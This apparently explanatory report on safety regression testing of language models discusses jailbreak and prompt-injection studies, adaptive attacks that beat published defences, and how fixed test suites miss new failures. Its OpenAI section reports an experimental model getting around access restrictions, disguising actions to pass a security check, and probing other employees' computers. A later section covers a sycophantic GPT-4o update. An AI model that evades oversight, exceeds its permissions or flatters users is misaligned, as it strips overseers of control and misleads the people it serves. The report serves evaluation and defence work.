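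Empty replies can distort the results even when every setting is the same. Suppose the old version has 30 successes in 1,000 attempts. The new version returns 300 empty replies, perhaps because it reached its token limit while reasoning, and 21 successes among the other 700. If the team excludes the empty replies, the attack success rate is unchanged at 3%. If the team counts them as refusals, the rate appears to improve to 2.1%. If the judge counts them as successes, it rises to 32.1%. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose judge counted replies as successes when they contained only a marker for unknown text or the end of the text. The researchers then filtered those replies out.

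Refusals are results and should be counted. If a model refuses 900 of 1,000 requests and gives harmful answers to 20 of the rest, its attack success rate is 2% of attempts, but 20% of the replies that were not refusals. A new version that refused less often could halve the second figure without becoming any safer. Kaplan retried up to three times when the model ran out of space before answering, and reported the number of unanswered questions separately. A team that retries should use the same rule for both versions and investigate any large change in the number of empty replies before comparing success rates.

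### When there is too little evidence

Testing agents at these sample sizes is expensive. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, calculates that detecting a ten-point drop in an agent's pass rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. At $5 to $15 per run, one regression check covering 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

Bhardwaj's solution includes sequential testing, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose an attack succeeded on 2% of tries against the old version, and the team wants to know whether the rate has risen to 4%. After each try, the team updates a ratio that compares how likely the results so far are under each rate. A success doubles the ratio, because it is twice as likely at 4%, and a refusal lowers it by about 2%. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the team reports a regression when the ratio reaches 16 and no regression when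 it falls to about 0.21. Five successes in the first 30 tries would be enough to report a regression, and 76 refusals in a row would be enough to report none. A fixed-size test would take about 390 tries. The method assumes the team already knows the old rate well. The team also has to set the stopping limits in advance, because checking an ordinary significance test after every try and stopping at the first significant result raises the false-alarm rate far above 5%.

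In Bhardwaj's experiments, sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78%. The 7,605 runs cost $227, about three cents each, so the savings are still untested on expensive agents, where they would matter most. Bhardwaj also compares patterns in agents' behaviour, such as which tools they call, and reports that this detected changes that pass rates missed. But an agent can change its behaviour without becoming less safe, so a detected change is a reason to investigate and doesn't measure harm.

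Bhardwaj would also let a test return "inconclusive" instead of pass or fail. The comparison of 20 and 30 successes would be inconclusive, because the results are consistent with both no change and a rate that has more than doubled. A release gate still has to pass or block the version. If it blocks only significant increases, a team can get almost any version through by running a small suite. Feng and colleagues' test assumes that a version is over the limit until the data show otherwise, so a suite that is too small blocks the release. This rule is safer for attacks that could cause serious harm, but it will also hold back some safe versions until the team runs more attempts.

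## Do new model versions lose protections that older ones had?

New versions sometimes lose protections, often while gaining others in the same release. In the best-documented case, Franco's study found that Fable 5.1 was more likely to help with harmful requests that came with a respectable reason. Anthropic's own tests also found this loss, though its size is uncertain.

### An outside study of three models

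Franco compared Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Every attack began from one of 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories, such as cybersecurity and child safety. Franco's software, HackAgent, ran four families of attack. In tree search, an attacker model writes several prompts, drops the weak ones and develops the rest. In iterative refinement, it rewrites a prompt after each refusal. In one-shot persuasion, it rewrites the request only once, for example by appealing to authority. The fourth family disguises the request in six fixed ways, such as Base64 encoding.

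A scoring model flagged apparent successes, and five judge models from different companies then reviewed them under Franco's four-out-of-five rule.

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both of these together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Iterative refinement (only some categories) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
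| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

Fable 5.1 faced only tree search and persuasion attacks, so the comparison of all three models is limited to those two families. Each model faced 15,652 attempts. Franco presents the results as progress from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, followed by a decline in Fable 5.1. But Opus and Fable are separate product lines, so only the move from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is an ordinary upgrade. The study did not include Opus 5, the direct successor to Opus 4.8.

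Some attacks succeeded more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, and others less often. Persuasion succeeded in 33 of 7,826 attempts on Fable 5 and in 597 on Fable 5.1. The rise was largest for crime and fraud, where the success rate went from 0.5% to 15.7%. Under tree search, however, the success rate on child-safety goals fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, which Franco takes as evidence that targeted repairs work. That gain almost disappears when the persuasion results are added. Tree search succeeded on 76 child-safety goals on Fable 5 and 41 on Fable 5.1, while persuasion succeeded on one and 34, for totals of 77 and 75.

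The models also failed on different subjects. Across both families, Opus 4.8 helped with phishing or ransomware in 26.7% of attempts, while the Fable models almost never did. Fable 5 did worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, which includes requests like the researcher's message about isolating a partner, and failed on 45.6% of those attempts. A company that switched from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1 might therefore see fewer failures in a security tool but more in a relationship-advice service.

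Fixed disguises succeeded only 80 times in 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5, so a suite made only of such attacks would have given both models nearly perfect scores. But tree search succeeded 667 times on Opus 4.8 and 393 times on Fable 5 with a sixth as many attempts, though one tree-search attempt can involve many prompts. Because Franco did not run the disguises on Fable 5.1, the study cannot show whether the newer version kept its protection against them.

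### How much of the loss could come from the test?

Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with the open model Qwen3-32B, and Fable 5.1 with the newer Qwen3.8-27B. Both attackers were versions that no longer refuse harmful requests. Franco gives three reasons to think that the change of attacker explains only part of the difference. A better attacker should help every kind of attack about equally, but persuasion gained far more than tree search. A better attacker also should not make any category look safer, but child-safety failures under tree search fell. Finally, the two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family.

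These reasons are weaker than they look. An attacker that writes better might help persuasion most, because persuasion depends entirely on the first draft, while tree search can recover from a poor one. Franco switched attackers because the first was no longer the strongest available, which suggests that the second was better.

The fall in child-safety failures may be partly an artefact, because Franco used a different scoring model for the tree search on Fable 5.1. The judges confirmed 93.8% of the successes it flagged, compared with 59.9% for Fable 5. The new scorer may have flagged only the clearest cases, and the judges never saw the replies it didn't flag. Fable 5.1's harmful replies may also have been easier to recognise, since the judges confirmed a larger share of its persuasion successes too, where the scorer had not changed.

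Replaying old prompts would remove much of the doubt. One-shot persuasion never uses the target's replies, so Franco could send Fable 5.1 the same prompts that the first attacker wrote for Fable 5. HackAgent logs every attempt, so those prompts should still exist. Franco suggests running the newer attacker on Fable 5 instead, but has not done so.

The models also differed in how often they replied at all. Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91% of attempts, Fable 5 in 56% and Fable 5.1 in 76%. Filters probably caused many of the empty replies. According to the Fable 5 system card (Anthropic, 2026), the API, which developers use to reach the model, by default blocks requests that a classifier flags and returns only a reason for the refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that outsiders met the same obstacle when they tried to measure Fable 5's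 capabilities.

Anthropic has since made its filters less restrictive. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that after an August update, Fable 5 passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. Some of Fable 5.1's extra failures may therefore involve requests that Fable 5's original filters would have stopped.

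To see whether the model itself had become weaker, Franco recalculated the rates using only attempts that got a reply. Tree search succeeded in 10.13% of these attempts on Opus 4.8, 9.74% on Fable 5 and 12.07% on Fable 5.1. Persuasion succeeded in 3.07%, 0.69% and 9.50%, respectively.

In the discussion of limitations, Franco writes that the tree-search gap between the two Fable versions is "exactly zero" among answered attempts, but the study's table lists rates of 9.74% and 12.07%, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. Franco uses the supposed absence of a gap to argue that the new attacker was not much stronger. The actual figures are consistent with a somewhat stronger attacker, though it would have to be much better at persuasion in particular to explain the nearly fourteenfold rise for that method.

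Another weakness of the recalculated rates is that each model answered a different set of prompts. If Fable 5's filters stopped the most dangerous requests, the requests it answered were milder than those Fable 5.1 answered. A fairer comparison would use only prompts that both models answered.

The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on the judging rule:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
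|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Opus 4.8 has the highest rate under the two most lenient rules, and Fable 5.1 has the highest under the other three. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule, so the loss of protection from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 does not depend on which rule Franco chose, although the absolute rates do. One judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, classified only 20% of the flagged replies as harmful, while the other four classified 58% to 67% as harmful, so a unanimous verdict mostly depends on Gemini. The first version of the study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used a majority vote of three judges and reported a rate of about 11% for tree search on Opus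 4.8. With five judges and the stricter rule, the rate is 8.5%.

Nobody has checked a large sample of the verdicts by hand. Franco read a small sample of the unanimous ones, found no systematic errors, and calls a larger audit the obvious next step. Franco's laboratory also built HackAgent, so it benefits when the tool appears effective. The persuasion loss may still be real, but the eighteenfold rise from 0.42% to 7.63% is a poor estimate of its size.

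### What Anthropic found in its own tests

Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 point in the same direction as Franco's result, though they did not use Franco's attackers. In one test, Anthropic sends single harmful requests in seven languages and measures how often the model avoids helping. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 gave harmless replies to 96.94% of the requests and Fable 5.1 to 94.67%, so the failure rate rose from about 3.1% to 5.3%. Anthropic's reviewers also found Fable 5.1 somewhat more easily swayed by framings that make a harmful request look legitimate. For example, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user called the request an academic or historical exercise.

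Anthropic attributes most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to name an injection dose but then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades strictly and counted many replies as failures even though they discouraged drug use. Franco, by contrast, found the largest losses in fraud, white-collar crime and psychological manipulation.

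Similar comparisons appear in Anthropic's other recent cards. The figures below are for the models without their production safeguards. The coding tests use the standard instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and the rest use no system prompt.

| Upgrade | Measure | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | Harmless replies to harmful requests | 97.46% | 96.34% |
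| | Refusals of harmless requests | 0.35% | 0.09% |
| | Appropriate conversations about self-harm | 61% | 69% |
| Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 | Refusals of malicious coding requests | 95.41% | 90.25% |
| | Help with legitimate security coding | 91.12% | 99.64% |
| | Appropriate conversations about self-harm | 70% | 54% |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | Harmless replies to harmful requests | 96.94% | 94.67% |
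| | Refusals of harmless requests | 0.01% | 0% |
| | Appropriate conversations about child safety | 88% | 84% |

Some of the losses seem to come from making the model more helpful. Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, refused fewer malicious coding requests than its predecessor but helped with far more legitimate ones. The same explanation fits Opus 5, which wrongly refused fewer harmless requests than Opus 4.8. It does not fit Fable 5.1, because Fable 5 already refused almost no harmless requests in this test, which left almost no room for improvement. Losses are also not inevitable. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 generally did as well as or better than Opus 4.7 on harmful requests, mental health, child safety and bias.

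The clearest gains are in resistance to prompt injection. Anthropic used an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 7.03% of attempts on Opus 4.8, 0.45% on Mythos 5 and none on Mythos Preview. Gray Swan had tuned the attacker on earlier models, so the newest model had an advantage. The result also depends on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. Adding safeguards to Mythos 5 cut the share of successful attempts slightly, to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11.

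### The self-harm regression in Fable 5

Anthropic tests how its models handle long conversations about suicide and self-harm by having another model play the user, then grading the whole conversation. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 behaved appropriately in 58% of these conversations, compared with 70% for Mythos Preview. Each figure has a margin of error of 13 or 14 points, so the scores alone don't show that protection declined. Anthropic's reviewers also read the conversations and found that Fable 5 more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker, which clinicians dispute and research has not shown to help. It was more likely to introduce a diagnosis, such as depression, that the user had not mentioned.

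Before launch, Anthropic changed the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer service. With the new instructions, Fable 5 behaved appropriately in 96% of conversations, compared with 85% for Opus 4.8, so consumers probably got better responses than before. The change reduced the substitute suggestions and the diagnoses, but had less effect on replies that described self-harm as an effective way of coping.

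The fix does not apply to companies that use the model through the API and write their own system prompts. Anthropic encourages them to add comparable protections, but a small company may not know that it needs to. The weakness also persisted in a later version, Fable 5.1, which Anthropic reports behaved appropriately in 60% of conversations without a system prompt and 94% on claude.ai. The model was less likely to suggest substitutes, but it still tended to describe self-harm as bringing relief.

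### Why the published scores are hard to compare

Comparing scores from different system cards can suggest improvements that did not happen. In July, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 gave harmless replies to 98.51% of single harmful requests on claude.ai. In September, it reported 99.54% for the same model and 99.53% for Fable 5.1. The two models' September scores are almost identical, but comparing Fable 5.1 with the July figure would suggest a gain of about one percentage point. The figures for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 were the same in both cards, so Anthropic had probably changed something specific to Fable 5, such as its system prompt. The tests also change. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that the company had replaced a small subset of the prompts by the time it compared Opus 4.1 with Opus 4 in August 2025.

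Anthropic avoided this problem in one of its cyberattack tests. Before releasing Fable 5.1, it removed two tasks, added seven and upgraded one of the graders. It then ran the revised test on the new model and on Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Fable 5.1 resisted the automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did.

OpenAI compares new models with recent snapshots of older ones, a practice it also mentions in its card for GPT-5.6. This is sensible for someone deciding whether to switch models today, but it can hide a slow decline. Suppose a model launches with a 2% failure rate, and later updates raise it to 4%. A successor that fails 3% of the time will look like an improvement, although it is worse than the model customers first received.

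OpenAI mostly reports gains. According to the website AI Productivity, GPT-5.4 Thinking did about as well as GPT-5.2 Thinking on standard safety tests and significantly better on self-harm and non-violent crime. The review *GPT-6 Astra*, on the forum LessWrong, repeats OpenAI's claim that the model resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessors. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI gives too little detail about its jailbreak reruns for readers to check it as closely as they can check the losses Anthropic published.

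### Which losses came to light before release

Anthropic's recurring tests caught the self-harm regression in Fable 5 and the rise in harmful replies from Fable 5.1 before launch. The scores showed that something had changed, and people read the conversations to work out what. Anthropic still released both models, relying on the claude.ai system prompt and the other safeguards around them.

Franco's study, which came after Fable 5.1's launch, showed how well cheap, automated persuasion worked on the model and for which subjects. Anthropic's summary of its own tests makes neither clear. Anthropic hired outside testers before the launch, and one, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours attacking the model without finding a universal jailbreak. But those testers were working on cyberattacks, a subject on which Franco also found the model hard to break. Across tree search and persuasion, 1.17%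 of cybersecurity attacks succeeded, compared with 13.52% for crime and fraud.

All of these losses involve failure types that Anthropic already knew about. It had described a weakness to fictional and role-play framings in its July card for Opus 5, and had flagged the self-harm substitutes in earlier cards. The repeated tests showed that known weaknesses had grown, but these results are weaker evidence that such tests can discover new ones.

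## What kinds of failure have fixed test suites missed?

Fixed suites have mostly missed new versions of attacks that developers already knew about. OpenAI has also described two failures that involved no attacker. In one, a model behaved in ways the company's tests did not cover. In the other, OpenAI's guidelines discouraged the behaviour, but nobody tested for it before release.

### Why old tests find fewer new problems

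Software testers call the tendency of a fixed test suite to miss the bugs that remain the "pesticide paradox", a term from Boris Beizer's *Software Testing Techniques*. In a passage from the 1990 edition, reproduced in textarcana's *Boris Beizer on why test suites wear out* (2011), Beizer writes that every method of preventing or finding bugs leaves behind subtler bugs that the method does not work on, much as spraying the same pesticide every year leaves the insects that survive it. To counter this, ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), a syllabus for trainee software testers, recommends changing old tests and writing new ones.

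Suppose a model has 100 weaknesses and an attack suite triggers 40 of them. The developers repair those 40, and the next run finds nothing. The suite will still detect any of the 40 that return, but it cannot find the other 60.

Attackers make the problem worse by abandoning prompts that have stopped working and looking for others. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers often test defences on public collections of jailbreaks and prompt injections, which worked on an earlier model when published. Developers can also tune a defence to such a collection. A low attack success rate may then show only that the attacks are old, as with the fixed disguises that almost never worked on the recent Claude models Franco tested.

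A suite also checks only for the harms its designers listed. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 blog post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests using AgentDojo, an open-source suite in which an agent does office tasks, travel bookings or banking while reading emails and files that may contain hidden instructions. AgentDojo had no tests for three serious outcomes: running an attacker's program on the user's computer, sending out the user's files in bulk, and sending personalised phishing emails to the user's contacts. When CAISI added tests for these, the agent frequently complied. Agents were already known to obey instructions in the material they read, but nobody had measured these consequences.

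A suite of jailbreaks and prompt injections, however large, misses harms that occur without an attacker. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) describes a method for generating situations in which the user's intentions are harmless or unclear and the agent causes damage because it misunderstands its surroundings. The researchers also measure how much of the range of unsafe outcomes a set of tests covers.

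### Fixed and adaptive attacks on the same targets

Researchers measure how much fixed attacks miss by running fixed and adaptive attacks on the same target. CAISI did this with an agent that ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted the standard attacks much better than the previous version. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random selection of tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office, then tried them on held-out tasks from the same office. The strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so they were not specific to the office tasks.

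A regression test using the standard attacks would have correctly shown that the new Sonnet resisted them better than the old one. But reading 11% as a determined attacker's chance of success would have been a mistake. CAISI also found that, on five malicious tasks, making 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

Nasr and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. The defences fell into four groups:

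- extra instructions in the prompt
- training on examples of attacks
- filters that screen what the model reads or writes
- hidden checks that the attacker supposedly does not know about

Their automated attacks worked in a loop much like Franco's tree search, developing the most promising prompts in each round. The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and checked the successful attacks by hand.

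Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Many of the successful prompts were fairly ordinary. One defence repeats the user's request after any outside text so the model does not lose track of it. An attack got past it by presenting the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before doing what the user wanted. For the defences that rely on extra instructions, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without the defence. The fixed tests had therefore missed new prompts for a known failure type.

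These rates come from a very strong attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed a lot of computing power, chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence, and let the attacker see each filter's confidence score, which an ordinary criminal would rarely see. They also tested some defences on different benchmarks, so the rates are not comparable with one another.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, used a much weaker attacker. A language model reads a ranked list of earlier injections, analyses why they succeeded or failed, and writes a new one. It gets six rounds, and the only feedback is how often each injection worked. Across ten defences and five models, these adaptive attacks still succeeded well above the rate for fixed attacks against many of the defences. The filter PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. The stronger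 attacker used by Nasr and colleagues got past the same filter 71% of the time, though their different setup may explain part of the gap. An adaptive test gives a lower limit on a system's weakness, and that limit rises with the attacker's skill and budget.

The AutoDojo results also show that a fixed suite can sample too narrow a range of user requests. Some requests specify the action, such as changing an address to one the user supplies. Others leave the action open, such as asking an agent to do everything on a to-do list, and an attacker can then disguise a malicious instruction as an ordinary item on the list. On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases with precise requests and 54.2% of cases with open ones. A suite made up mostly of precise requests would miss much of this risk.

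A low success rate for fixed attacks may not be due to the defence. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence installed, so any defence added to that model would have looked excellent.

Smaller studies have found similar results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful fixed and adaptive attacks on each of several defences. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the fixed attacks had an average success rate of 21.7%, and the adaptive attacks 41.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points.

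The exception is a group of defences that restrict what an agent can do, whatever its instructions. Progent, for example, checks each tool call against a set of rules. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) found that Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks on a small open model from 25.8% to 4.2%. Their adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. They describe this as a small test of a single handwritten attack template on a weak model. Ma, Li and colleagues, who tested more models with a better attacker, also found that most defences of this kind held up. Some of that team developed ROPE, one of these defences, so independent tests would be useful. Such defences can also stop agents from doing legitimate work. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall in the AutoDojo tests, but on four of the five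 models it reduced the number of ordinary tasks agents completed more than any other defence did.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Relies on the model's own training | 11% | 81% | CAISI |
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell instructions from data | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
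| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard | Filters what the agent reads | 0% | 28.0% | Ma, Li and colleagues |
| DataFilter | Filters what the agent reads | 12.6% | 33.4% | Ma, Li and colleagues |
| DRIFT | Restricts tool calls, with a model as one of the checks | 2.6% | 6.4% | Ma, Li and colleagues |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls by rule | 4.2% | 2.6% | Narisetty and colleagues |

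The percentages are shares of test cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's instruction. An adaptive attacker may have discarded many drafts before the one that was counted.

A failed adaptive attack is also weak evidence of robustness. *RAISED* (2026), which introduces a newer defence against prompt injection, claims robustness only to fixed attacks. The researchers tried an adaptive method that learns from its successes, but it never succeeded against most combinations of model and defence, so it had nothing to learn from. They conclude that the failed run is not evidence of robustness.

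CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a public contest in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. Participants found at least one successful attack on every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but attacks on weaker models did not transfer as well to more robust ones. A suite that a team collected from its older, weaker models will therefore tend to be too easy for its new one.

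### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes failures by an experimental model that could work on a problem alone for very long periods. OpenAI had announced about two months earlier that the model had disproved a mathematical conjecture. A limited number of staff then used it under monitoring, and it behaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured.

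In one incident, OpenAI was testing the model on a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a significant improvement. Although OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, the model followed the challenge's rules, which called for submitting results to a public website. OpenAI's restrictions on outside access should have stopped it, but it spent an hour looking for a way around them and found one. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

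Another time, the model discovered that other systems had solved the problem it was working on and tried to get their private solutions. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing to get past the check. It said so openly in its reasoning and its comments to the user.

OpenAI's tests missed a new type of failure. Nobody had written a malicious prompt, so new wordings of old jailbreaks would not have revealed the problem. The model had not lost a protection either. Earlier models went back to the user when they hit a restriction, so they would have passed a test of whether a model respects its limits, partly because they gave up easily. The older safeguards judged one action at a time, and OpenAI explains that each action in a series can look acceptable even when the series leads to a result that nobody would approve. OpenAI does not list the tests it had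 run, so outsiders cannot judge how close any of them came to catching this.

OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new evaluations based on the incidents. It reports that as the model improved on these evaluations, it also behaved more safely in real use, but gives no figures. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training the model to remember them kept it within its limits for longer. OpenAI also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause the work and alert the user.

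Before restoring limited access, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The examples are not entirely reassuring, since these attempts did little harm partly because they failed. In one, the model tried to reach other employees' computers without a good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out.

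The replay was more a confirmation test than a search for new problems, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards after studying these same incidents. The model also did not always attempt the same misconduct again, because of chance and gaps in the reconstruction. OpenAI says it saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

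On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), calls this a safety concern, especially for people who have mental health problems or become emotionally dependent on the model.

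By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first public statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

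Before the release, the model went through several kinds of review:

| Review step | What it found |
|---|---|
| Stored tests of skills, usefulness and personality | The results generally looked good |
| Safety tests that could block a release | These mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some testers said that the model felt slightly off |
| A trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new version |

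OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among the checks it ran before a release, although it already knew about the risk. Its staff had been discussing the risk for some time, its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, and its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

A fixed suite would probably have been enough here. It could have contained a few hundred messages in which users describe a bad plan or an unfair grievance, and a judge could have compared how often the old and new versions simply agreed. No attacker was adapting to the tests, and OpenAI already had a written rule to base the judge's instructions on.

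The trial with users was a poor substitute, because people tend to like agreeable answers, and OpenAI admits that user feedback can favour them. The company had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used that approval to check the result, so the same bias affected both steps.

The expert testers did notice something, although some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI chose to trust the favourable numbers over their doubts, and later said this was the wrong decision. It has since promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when it can't measure them precisely, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also plans to let some users volunteer to try certain updates early.

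### The case for keeping fixed suites

Defenders of fixed suites can reasonably reply to the experiments that a regression suite exists to preserve existing protections, and that discovering new failures is a separate task. ISTQB makes the same distinction. It warns that repeated tests become less effective at finding new defects, but says that repeating them can be useful in automated regression testing. Zhou also separates the two tasks, with an exploration stage in which people or automated attackers look for new failures and a consolidation stage that turns some of those failures into repeatable tests.

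Old attacks also remain dangerous because many people who want to misuse a model will copy a prompt from the internet instead of inventing one. A model that starts to fail on old prompts again has therefore become easier to misuse. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have some practical value against unsophisticated attackers, even though their attacks beat every filter they tested. Anthropic caught the losses in Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 by rerunning known tests.

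The defence works only if the company also does the exploration and people interpret the suite's scores correctly. Narisetty and colleagues argue that researchers misinterpreted results on fixed benchmarks, taking resistance to a known set of attacks as resistance to attackers. The defence does not apply to the sycophancy case, because OpenAI had already identified the concern and only needed to add it to the tests.

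Adding stronger attacks to the suite helps only temporarily. Ma, Li and colleagues have published a library of the injections their adaptive method produced, and CAISI has released its additions to AgentDojo. Copying the injections into a suite makes the test harder, but they are then fixed, and developers can tune their defences to them as they did to the old attacks.

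## Can automated attackers find new failures, or are people still needed?

Automated attackers find new failures, but most are new ways to trigger types of failure that someone has already described to the software. People still have to describe those types, check the results, and notice behaviour that nobody thought to describe. Software developers have more experience with this division of work because they have used fuzzing for years, in which a tool feeds a program generated inputs until something breaks.

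### Continuous fuzzing of software

Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source software. By May 2025 it had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs, according to *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2026).

*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) describes how the fuzzers work. Each fuzzer keeps a pool of inputs. It picks one, changes it slightly (perhaps by flipping a single bit) and runs the program on the result. If the program crashes, the fuzzer reports a bug. If it doesn't crash but runs code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds the new input to the pool so it can change it further later.

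OSS-Fuzz also does regression testing while it looks for new failures. When it finds a bug, it saves the input that triggered it and reruns that input until the program handles it properly (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023, *What Happens When We Fuzz?*).

Most of the bugs the fuzzer finds were introduced recently. Zhu and Böhme (2021), in *Regression Greybox Fuzzing*, studied about 23,000 of these bugs and classified 77% as regressions, meaning that a recent code change introduced them, even if the program had never had them before. A newly added project usually produces two or three bug reports a day while the fuzzer works through the existing bugs. The rate then settles at three or four a week because developers keep introducing new bugs. Regressions make up 20% of projects' first reports and 92% after a few hundred reports.

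Estimates of how recent these changes are vary with the dating method. Ding and Le Goues used the service's own records and calculated that a typical bug was five days old when the fuzzer found it. Keller, Meyers and Meneely instead traced repaired lines back through each project's history and found a median lifespan of 324 days, though they could do this for fewer than a fifth of 44,102 reports.

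### What carries over to language models

Language models, like other software, keep acquiring new failures as they change, so a team needs fresh attacks after each change as well as its stored ones. The 77% figure doesn't apply to them, because it describes programs whose developers can trace a bug to a particular change. A comparable figure for a language model would require rerunning thousands of newly found jailbreaks on older checkpoints, which usually only the model's developer can do.

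Fuzzers also have two signals that attackers of language models lack. The first is a crash, which leaves little doubt that something went wrong, whereas a judge has to decide whether a model's reply is harmful. The second is code coverage, which shows when a fuzzer has reached new code even if nothing breaks. A language model runs much the same code for every prompt, so coverage reveals almost nothing about which weaknesses an attacker has tried. Researchers often compare embeddings instead, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, but prompts with different embeddings may still exploit the same weakness.

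A fuzzer can also concentrate on the most recently changed code, as Zhu and Böhme's does. Application developers can similarly aim attacks at a new tool. Retraining a model, however, can alter its behaviour on any subject.

Some fuzzing practices would do harm in testing AI models. OSS-Fuzz usually ignores bugs that it cannot reproduce, unless they appear very often. Ding and Le Goues classified 13% of the reported bugs as unreliable in this way, and developers had left 86% of those unfixed, compared with 12% of the others. A jailbreak that works on 2% of tries would look like an unreliable bug, although a patient user could still exploit it.

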